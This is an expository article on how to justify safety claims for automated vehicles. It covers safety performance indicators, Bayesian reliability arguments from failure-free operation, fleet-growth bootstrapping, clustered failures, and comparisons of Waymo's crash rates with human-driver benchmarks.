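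In the last step, the responsible organisation responds to a breach by working out which parts of the safety case depend on the failed claim. It then either documents a rebuttal or takes action, such as lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain places or grounding the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept that a rebuttal might point to other sensors that still detect the pedestrians, or to the absence of significant incidents. The other sensors are a good reason if somebody has tested them on the same encounters, but the absence of incidents is a poor one because it repeats the reasoning that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

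### Checking the indicators

An indicator can stay within its limit while the claim it monitors is false. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that an indicator seldom covers every way a claim can fail, and that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator. They conclude that a developer who relies on indicators must argue for them like any other part of the safety case. The argument has to show that the indicators cover the safety case well enough, that engineers receive and analyse breaches in time, and that the response to those breaches works.

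Ratiu and colleagues then look for defeaters of this argument and propose further monitors, which they call meta-SPIs, to detect them. One flags crashes that happened without a breach of any lower-level indicator. Another flags repeat breaches that occur before engineers have finished analysing the last one, a sign that the team can't keep up. A third checks whether breaches continue after the operator has restricted the fleet.

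A monitor triggered by an unpredicted crash can improve the indicators only after harm has occurred. The backlog check is more useful early on because it needs only the dates of breaches and of completed analyses. Neither Ratiu and colleagues nor Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had tried their proposals on a fleet in service. Both explain well how to find candidate indicators but offer no evidence that fleets monitored this way have fewer accidents.

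### Revising the risk estimate for a taxiing aircraft

A breach shows that part of the safety case is wrong, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the term *dynamic safety case* for a safety case that engineers keep revising with operational data. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to use such data to revise the risk estimate as well.

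The example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. The runway is wet, the light is fading and visibility is poor. If something obscures the markings, the network may misjudge the aircraft's position. A safeguard should then disengage the network. If the safeguard fails, the aircraft may stray too far from the centreline, and emergency braking is the last defence before it runs off the side. All the figures are invented for illustration.

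Before deployment, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests (75%). Denney and Pai want it to do somewhat better in service, so they set the limit at two failures in ten taxi operations. Managers then decide to get aircraft off the runway faster and let them stray further before the network disengages. In the next ten operations, the safeguard fails four times by its original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition because a relaxed one would hide some of the failures.

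The revised estimate pools the tests with the service record:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30 / 42 = 71.4%

The four failures also mean that something obscured the markings at least four times. This raises the estimated probability of obscured markings from 10 in 200 (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%). With both changes, the probability of running off the side rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations. The new risk is 1.49 times the approved one but stays in the category "low".

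Managers next allow the aircraft to stray even further before emergency braking starts, and the braking now works only 96% of the time. The risk rises to about 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and over the limit, although no aircraft has left the runway. The second change alone multiplies the risk by ten. If the risk is proportional to the chance that braking fails, the braking must have worked about 99.6% of the time before, so a drop of about 3.6 percentage points means ten times as many failures.

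Safety researchers call this gradual loss of margin *practical drift*. Each relaxation brings a benefit and no visible harm, so people come to regard it as normal. A trend in the risk ratio can reveal the drift even when the category stays the same.

The example's limit of two failures is too strict for such a short record, because a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed it in 47% of ten-operation samples and fail four or more times in 22% of them.

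The calculation is also inconsistent about how often the safeguard was needed. It counts ten attempts, six of them successful, but records obscured markings on only four occasions. Either the markings were obscured four times and the safeguard failed every time, or they were obscured ten times and it failed four times. In the published figures, the risk from obscured markings rises by a factor of about 1.5, whereas consistent counting would give about 1.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. An operator using this method therefore has to log every time a safeguard was needed, not only the times it failed.

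### Doubts about a construction zone

Denney and Pai update a figure that came from tests. Many claims in a safety case have no such figure, only the opinions of the engineers who reviewed them. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) use those opinions to decide which claims need an indicator. Their example is a function that steers a car through roadworks.

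They rely on Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning that keeps doubt separate from disbelief. In ordinary probability, someone who gives a claim a 30% chance of being true gives it a 70% chance of being false. Dempster-Shafer theory allows that person to assign 0.3 to belief, 0.3 to disbelief and the remaining 0.4 to uncertainty, meaning that the evidence does not settle the matter. For each claim, an expert gives a decision from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and states from 0 to 1 how much information supports it. These convert as follows:

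- belief = decision − (1 − confidence) / 2
- disbelief = (1 + confidence) / 2 − decision
- uncertainty = 1 − confidence

An undecided expert (0.5) with a confidence of 0.6 produces the values 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If a decision is too extreme for the stated confidence, the method adjusts it so that no value is negative.

| Claim (simplified) | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects objects early enough to avoid them | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
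| The controller plans a path that avoids collisions | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The controller keeps errors small | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The steering and speed variables are well defined | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Engineers have analysed varying road conditions | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Top claim: the car gets through safely | 0.017 | 0.548 | 0.435 |

The top claim depends on all five others, so the method multiplies their belief values, which gives 0.017. This should not be read as a 1.7% chance that the car is safe, because multiplying treats the five doubts as unrelated and the result shrinks as the argument becomes more detailed. For a safety case with 100 such claims, each with a belief value of 0.99, the result would be only 0.37.

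The individual values are more useful. Laxman and colleagues examine every lowest-level claim with an uncertainty above 0.2, which is three of the five. They look for defeaters that rebut the claim, undercut the step from the evidence to the claim, or undermine the evidence. When only data from the road can resolve a doubt, they define an indicator.

The claim about steering and speed, for example, might fail if the controller keeps reaching the limit of what it can command. Test results do not show how often that will happen in traffic, so two indicators count how often the controller's output reaches its upper and lower limits. A third counts objects that the car detects too late. The fourth counts how often emergency braking starts when the car has not recognised the type of situation, which would suggest that the engineers' list of situations is incomplete.

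Selecting claims by uncertainty alone would miss any claim that an expert is certain is false. A developer should therefore also examine claims with high disbelief. Laxman and colleagues specified what the four indicators count, but they left placeholders for the thresholds and had not yet collected any data from the road.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) gets further with a similar function, though only in simulation. Its software detects traffic cones, and in tests it found 2,334 and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. The monitor then takes ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation in each frame where the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

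Because so many test results support the claim, a few violations would barely change the estimate under a standard Bayesian update. If five of ten frames were violations and each frame counted as much as one cone in the tests, the estimate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty. Their rule first pools the new evidence with the old, then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly.

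This makes a good alarm, but the result is no longer an estimate of how often the software finds cones. The rule also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, even though a car passing a row of half-hidden cones may miss the same ones in several groups. The simulator supplies the position of every cone, but on a real road the monitor would need another source for this information, as it would for missed pedestrians.

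### Do near misses and hard braking predict crashes?

Most of these measures are *leading indicators*, which count events thought to precede harm, rather than *lagging indicators*, which count harm that has happened. Under UL 4600, a safety case cannot rely on lagging indicators alone.

Leading indicators provide far more data, but TRL warns that nobody has yet established how they relate to the risk from automated vehicles, and nobody can before deployment. It still recommends recording close approaches, disengagements of the automation, harsh acceleration or braking, and traffic offences. It chose these partly because the data are available and partly because most are associated with crashes among human drivers.

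TRL also proposes a test of whether a leading measure is worth keeping, in which analysts review a sample of the events it recorded. If 10% were collisions, 60% near-collisions and 30% false alarms, the measure captures seven times as many risky events as collisions alone. If the other 90% were all false alarms, it captures no risky events beyond the collisions. The test is a good way to remove useless triggers, but it does not show that the measure predicts crashes, because it relies on the assumption that near-collisions do.

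Li, Shahane and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report the largest recent test of hard braking as an indicator of crash risk in *From Lagging to Leading* (2026). They compared hard-braking records from cars connected to Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold for hard braking as 3 m/s². Stretches of road with recorded hard braking outnumbered those with reported crashes by 18 to 1. After allowing for traffic, road type, ramps and lanes, Li and colleagues found that stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states.

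The link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. With natural logarithms, a stretch of road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The California result is statistically significant, but the sample of about 100,000 stretches was large enough to detect a very weak relationship. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the difference between the states.

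One example is a motorway junction in the San Francisco Bay Area, with about 70 times the average rate of hard braking on Californian freeways and a crash every six weeks. It is reportedly the freeway stretch with the highest crash rate, so it illustrates the link between hard braking and crashes but can't be used to measure how reliable that link is.

The study's braking data are from a recent month and its crash data from the preceding years, so the hard braking did not come before the crashes, despite the title. The comparison shows that dangerous places tend to remain dangerous, which is useful to a road authority, but a vehicle developer wants to know whether a car or software version that brakes hard more often will crash more often on the same roads. Arora and Li state that their results support no conclusion about driving behaviour independent of location. An automated car might brake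 hard more often because it is cautious.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Junctions with more hard braking generally had more of these crashes, especially where drivers braked more than 400 feet before the stop line. Eight junctions is a small sample, and hard braking should predict rear-end crashes better than any other type.

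*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) compares near-crashes, rated by severity, with real crashes, using 2,000 events from a large American study of everyday driving. Near-crashes of moderate and high severity were useful substitutes for crashes, but their validity for extreme crashes, which matter most, has yet to be established. The data also come only from human drivers.

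The usual reply is that waiting for crashes would be worse. TRL estimates that a fleet of 100 automated vehicles would have to drive day and night at 20 mph for almost 35 years without a death to show that it matches the fatality rate on British urban roads. The software would change many times in those years, and people might be hurt while the operator waited.

That is a strong argument for collecting leading indicators, but it doesn't make them valid predictors. How well they need to predict risk depends on how they are used. A developer who treats fewer hard stops as proof of lower risk needs evidence that the two are correlated. No such evidence is needed to disprove an assumption that cars ahead never brake harder than 8 m/s², because one reliable measurement of 9 m/s² is enough.

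UL 4600 recommends comparing the harm predicted by leading indicators with the harm that follows, and recalibrating the indicators. That comparison will take decades for deaths in a small fleet. TRL expects minor collisions to give some insight into severe ones much sooner, although the link between the two also needs testing.

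## How much operation without failure supports a safety claim?

A small fleet may operate for decades before there are enough deaths to test a forecast, but the distance it has driven without a death is also evidence. A short formula converts that distance into a safety claim.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile and that what happens in one mile is independent of every other. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, the developer must drive so far that a fleet with a rate of λ or worse would have at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

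e^(−λn) ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet must drive without a death for the distance over which a fleet with a death rate at the limit would average three deaths.

The usual limit is a *benchmark*, the crash rate (normally that of human drivers) with which a system's rate is compared. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, used the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table adds two benchmarks for crashes, the study's national figure for reported crashes and the rate in a hypothetical city with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

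| Event | Benchmark per million miles | Miles needed without one, at 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported crash, national figure | 1.9 | 1.6 million | 26 days |
| Police-reported crash, assumed city figure | 4.06 | 0.74 million | 12 days |

The distances differ so much because the required distance is inversely proportional to the event rate. Each row gives the distance over which three events are expected, and at the city rate police-reported crashes are 372 times as frequent as deaths.

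A developer who uses the 12-day record to support the claim about deaths must assume that the automated cars' crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers, who cause about one death per 174 reported crashes. That assumption would be false for a car that avoids scrapes in car parks but fails to detect stationary lorries on motorways.

The shuttle's 10,000 passes without hitting anyone support a claim, at 95% confidence, of less than one collision per 3,300 passes. Only five of those passes involved a scooter, and at the same confidence those five are compatible with a probability p of hitting the rider as high as 45% per pass, found by solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05.

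The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no safer than the benchmark would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a fleet that passes is safe. Many safe fleets would also fail. A fleet with half the benchmark death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe as the benchmark has a 74% chance. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

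Stronger claims require far more driving. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to show that the fleet is safer at all. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a difference barely too large to attribute to chance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

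Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, lists other problems that undermine such a calculation. The human rate is hard to determine, and companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look safer. The software and the surroundings also keep changing. With weekly updates, the 100 cars would go through about 650 software versions in 12.5 years.

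Another member of the list, Derek Jones, suspected the RAND researchers of picking numbers to fit a conclusion they had already reached. Strigini (2025) replied that the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. In his view, it is useful to check a claim under the best possible conditions, where nothing changes and every mile counts as evidence, because people still claim great safety on far too little evidence. That seems the right way to use the 275-million-mile figure. But the calculation ignores everything the developer knew about the car before its first mile.

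### What a clean record adds to earlier belief

The argument predates self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is less strict than it sounds, since it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

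They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a *prior* (the probabilities that an assessor gives to each possible failure rate beforehand) and updates it with the data to give a *posterior*. An assessor who knows nothing might treat all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This gives even odds that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. An assessor who wanted even odds of another billion failure-free hours would first need to see a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years of operation.

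An assessor with relevant experience can start with an informed belief about a system's reliability, but most of the final confidence then comes from that experience. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an assessor must believe before a test of 1,000 hours without failure to conclude afterwards that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor already put that chance at 45.8% before the test.

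Finding and fixing faults has a similar limit. In the test data of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare, and removing each one improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failure afterward can give confidence that it didn't.

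Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheap computing had already made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up could be trusted. They would now put more emphasis on confidence in the claim.

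An example from Strigini's 2025 workshop slides shows why. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. Someone boarding a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong, which gradually falls as the model operates safely.

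### Conservative Bayesian inference

Standard Bayesian inference requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. Nobody can derive one from design reviews and test reports, so analysts often choose one for mathematical convenience. When the data contain no failures, the result can depend heavily on that choice.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for only a few beliefs that he or she can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with them and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem with three inputs:

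- ε is the engineering goal, here 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundred times safer than human drivers.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the vehicle meets this goal.
- A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile is the best rate that any vehicle could achieve, since a tyre can always burst.

The claim is still that the death rate is below the human benchmark, p. If nobody has died, the worst-case prior puts all its weight on two rates. The belief that the vehicle meets the goal goes on ε itself, where a good vehicle is least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, because a vehicle that barely misses the benchmark is the unsafe vehicle most likely to produce one. Bayes' theorem then gives

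confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this equal to C and solving for the distance gives

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

With θ at 90%, the assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving without failure has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. The distance rises to 273 million miles with θ at 50%, close to the RAND figure, and to 476 million with θ at 10%. With θ at 95%, the assessor needs no driving because they already have the required confidence.

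The saving therefore comes entirely from the 90%, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, together with the history of similar systems. The history alone is unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who knows nothing else should put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier successes. By the zero-failure rule, showing that even one earlier vehicle met this engineering goal would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

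The method does stop the assessor from claiming more than the stated beliefs support. For example, no amount of driving without a death will justify a claim stricter than ε.

With the inputs above, a single death raises the total mileage the theorem requires from 69 million to about 1.56 billion miles. The worst-case prior now places the good vehicle at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts against it as heavily as it can. The floor made no difference while nobody had died, but a floor of 10⁻¹² would now reduce the requirement to 0.92 billion miles. After a death, the assessor therefore needs good grounds for the chosen floor, which nobody can measure directly.

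### Letting a small fleet earn its growth

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that, because of these distances, it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the roads. Developers usually respond by starting with a small fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast a fleet may grow.

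They replace the claim about a rate with a claim about a limited period, such as a 95% chance of no mishap in the next year. The main input is P, the prior probability that the system has no safety-relevant design fault at all. Suppose the fleet has operated without a mishap and the operator wants to run it for k times as much again. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past operation unharmed. The chance of a mishap in the future operation is then

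(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / [P + (1 − P)x]

The method uses whichever x makes this largest. The worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one would probably stay hidden. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.7 and the chance of a mishap is 6%.

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the total amount of operation that the evidence supports. A growing fleet reaches this horizon sooner. The table gives the horizon for a 95% chance of no mishap, after one year of operation without one. The last column assumes that vehicles have entered service at a steady rate since the start of that year and will continue to do so.

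| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Horizon for a constant fleet | Horizon for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 82% | 1 | 1 year | 5 months |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years | 17 months |
| 93% | 10 | 10 years | 28 months |

In one example, five vehicles operate in a restricted environment for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years of operation with the same fleet. If ten new vehicles enter service every month, that horizon shrinks to about ten months. If three are added each month for the first year and ten a month afterwards, it stays above 15 months. In both cases, the horizon grows again if no mishap occurs.

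This suits a lorry in a mine or a crane in a factory, where an assessor might reasonably believe that the control system is fault-free. Few people would believe that of a car on public roads. For cars, Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for early testing only, in which the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km. If a 90% chance of no mishap is acceptable, k is 3, and the developer may run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If each car drives 10,000 km a month, the approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months.

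By the end of the third month, these cars have driven 130,000 km. Bootstrapping can keep the risk of each step within an agreed limit, but showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes a far longer record. The calculation also assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same as the fleet grows, which is doubtful if the new cars go to a new city.

### When the log omits the type of failure

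These calculations need only the number of failures and the amount of operation. Many logs contain little more, because classifying each failure takes time and expert judgement. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined how the missing detail affects a safety claim.

The example is a monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes, for instance by braking. It can raise a false alarm, with probability p per decision, or miss a real danger, with probability q. A detailed log shows which error occurred, but a coarse log shows only that the monitor was wrong. The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that p + q is no more than 1.09 in 10 billion, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly higher limit.

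As long as the monitor makes no errors, the two logs support the same claim. The probability of n correct decisions is (1 − p − q)^n, which depends only on p + q, so the extra detail makes no difference.

Now suppose that the monitor misses a danger. The likelihood of the record (the probability of these data for given values of p and q) depends on the log:

- coarse log: (p + q)(1 − p − q)^(n−1)
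- detailed log: q(1 − p − q)^(n−1)

Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further correct decisions would restore the 95% confidence. If the error follows about 900 billion correct decisions, the coarse log requires roughly 10 billion more and the detailed log roughly 10 trillion. If 10,000 cars ran nonstop and each made ten decisions a second, they would take a little over a day to make 10 billion decisions and about three years to make 10 trillion.

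After such a long clean record, the limit that the assessor can claim is less than 1% above the engineering goal. In the coarse log, a monitor that just meets the goal is almost as likely to produce an error as one that just exceeds the limit, so an error hardly affects the assessor's confidence. With the detailed log, a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor's errors are nearly all false alarms, with misses as rare as the assumed floor of one in 10¹⁵, which would make one miss strong evidence that the monitor is not good.

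The factor of a thousand is specific to this extreme case. If the error came after only 69 million correct decisions, the requirements from the same theorems would differ by only a few per cent, because an error by a good monitor would then be almost impossible even under the coarse analysis.

The result is worse still if the assessor sets a floor for the sum of p and q but not for each separately. Those beliefs allow that good monitors never miss a danger. If so, a single miss shows that the monitor is not a good one, so the lowest defensible confidence falls to zero and no amount of further success restores it. This drop follows from the assessor's beliefs and is not a discovery about monitors. The assessor can avoid it with evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of error, such as results from comparable systems.

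The coarse analysis is less cautious than it looks. It uses the worst-case prior, but the guarantee holds only for the evidence that went into the calculation. If an assessor can't recover the missing labels, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the detailed analysis for every possible combination of labels and using the lowest result. For example, two unlabelled errors could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each.

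Labelling errors is also difficult. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. The developer has to use data recorded before the car braked to infer what would have happened otherwise, and the theorems assume that the resulting label is correct.

### When failures come in clusters

Decisions a tenth of a second apart share the same rain, the same road and often the same pedestrian, so they are hardly independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replaced the assumption of independence with a model that has two parameters. One is the overall probability of failure, x. The other, written here as r, is the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. The chance of n successes in a row is

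(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

If r equals x, failures are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)^n. A system that fails on 1% of demands then has about a 0.004% chance of 1,000 successes in a row. If r is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 36%. If r is 0.999, it is 98%. All three versions fail equally often in the long run, but only the first is almost certain to fail during a test of 1,000 demands.

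In their own example, Salako and Muhammad set a limit of one error per 100 decisions and an engineering goal of one per 10,000, then added doubt about whether errors are independent. As correct decisions accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first. Unless the assessor is completely certain that errors are independent, it then falls and eventually approaches zero.

A simplified calculation shows how more success can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

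- The monitor is good, with independent errors once in 10,000 decisions (90% likely).
- It is bad, with independent errors once in 50 (9% likely).
- It is equally bad, but its errors are so tightly clustered that it has a 98% chance of a clean record of any length considered here (1% likely).

| Correct decisions in a row | Confidence that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% |
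| 10,000 | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

The first 1,000 decisions without an error practically rule out the bad monitor with independent errors, so confidence rises. A much longer run favors the clustered monitor over the good one. The good monitor should make about one error in 10,000 decisions, so it is very unlikely to make 100,000 without one. The clustered monitor could easily do so if the conditions in which it fails have not yet occurred.

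Confidence falls this far partly because the calculation assumes the monitor cannot be better than the goal. If the assessor assigned five percentage points of the initial 90% to the possibility that the monitor practically never fails, confidence would level off at about 84%. The conservative method includes that possibility only if the assessor can justify it. An operator should ask whether a clean record covers the conditions in which failures might cluster, rather than conclude from the table that a clean record is bad news.

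More decisions under the same conditions can't show how reliably a system will perform under different ones. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, keeps a separate failure probability for each type of situation, so success in one does not automatically count as success in another. Even within one situation, successes can be related. A week of an autonomous shuttle's passes in the same low evening sun may be closer to one test than to hundreds of independent tests.

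## What do crash comparisons with human drivers show?

A robotaxi fleet that drives for long enough will be in crashes, including many that other road users cause. To judge whether the fleet crashes too often, its developer needs to know how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. Nobody can observe that, so developers use the crash records of ordinary drivers instead, and the human driver has become the most used analogue in the field. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

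The comparison uses the number of crashes and miles driven for the fleet and for human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. That figure depends heavily on which crashes and miles are counted for each group.

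### Building the benchmark

A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles too. Waymo's safety data web page gives US figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet as good as the average driver would look almost 80% worse if it were compared with the lower figure.

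Location affects the comparison even more. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's current rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' estimate.

Part of the difference comes from a correction for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the reported number of human crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across all its cities would be about 74% instead of 82%.

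That leaves a factor of about 3.6 in San Francisco, most of which is probably due to geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars kept roughly to San Francisco itself during the study. Waymo starts from county figures and weights each small patch of the map by its share of Waymo's own miles. This gives the most weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time and where people crash more often. Waymo's method is the better match in principle, but it relies on estimates of how far people drive in each patch, and human mileage is hard to estimate even for a whole city. The official estimate of human mileage for the San Francisco area rose by 28% from 2023 to 2024, while police-reported crashes fell by 4%. Waymo's 2024 crash rate was 31% below the human rate using the 2024 mileage, but would have been 46% below it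 using the 2023 mileage.

Both benchmarks leave out freeways, where 22% of the human crashes took place. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study. Waymo also limits its benchmark to passenger vehicles, which Teoh and colleagues did not do because these vehicles account for over 90% of urban driving. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day because the mileage data don't show when people drive.

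### How IIHS coded the crashes

Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. At first they had to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers report far less, so Teoh and colleagues had to make the two records comparable. They excluded company-reported crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human record.

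The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded 239 incidents that did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes (for instance, a parking barrier coming down on a car) or happened while a human was driving. They excluded two more that had no usable description. That left 736 crashes with the automation engaged, across all companies.

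For each crash, the three researchers read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off as reportable. They did not treat a complaint of pain as a reason to report if the person who complained left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as reportable, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation.

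The result depends heavily on which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting only the 25 definite cases would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers, and counting all 372 would put it 83% above. The second figure is not a serious estimate, because most of the 372 were trivial. (In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported to date, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more.) Waymo would match human drivers only if 203 of the 372 were reportable, which would mean the researchers had misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected.

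There are signs that Teoh and colleagues rejected too many crashes, though nowhere near that many. The federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses". Teoh and colleagues conclude that the police may have heard of fewer crashes than the study counted, which would make its result conservative. But their percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they judged reportable. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83, which would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human one. This count isn't clearly better, because officers can attend a scratched bumper without filing a report, and a robotaxi company may call them more readily than a driver would.

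In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a large language model apply a similar test. On roughly the same set of crashes, it judged 26.8% reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the human coders. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, the gap would be about 61%. The model is not reliable either, since edits to the accounts that should have made no difference changed its judgment in 18% of cases. The gap is still large after all these corrections.

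### Results by city and type of crash

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Range allowing for chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
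| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

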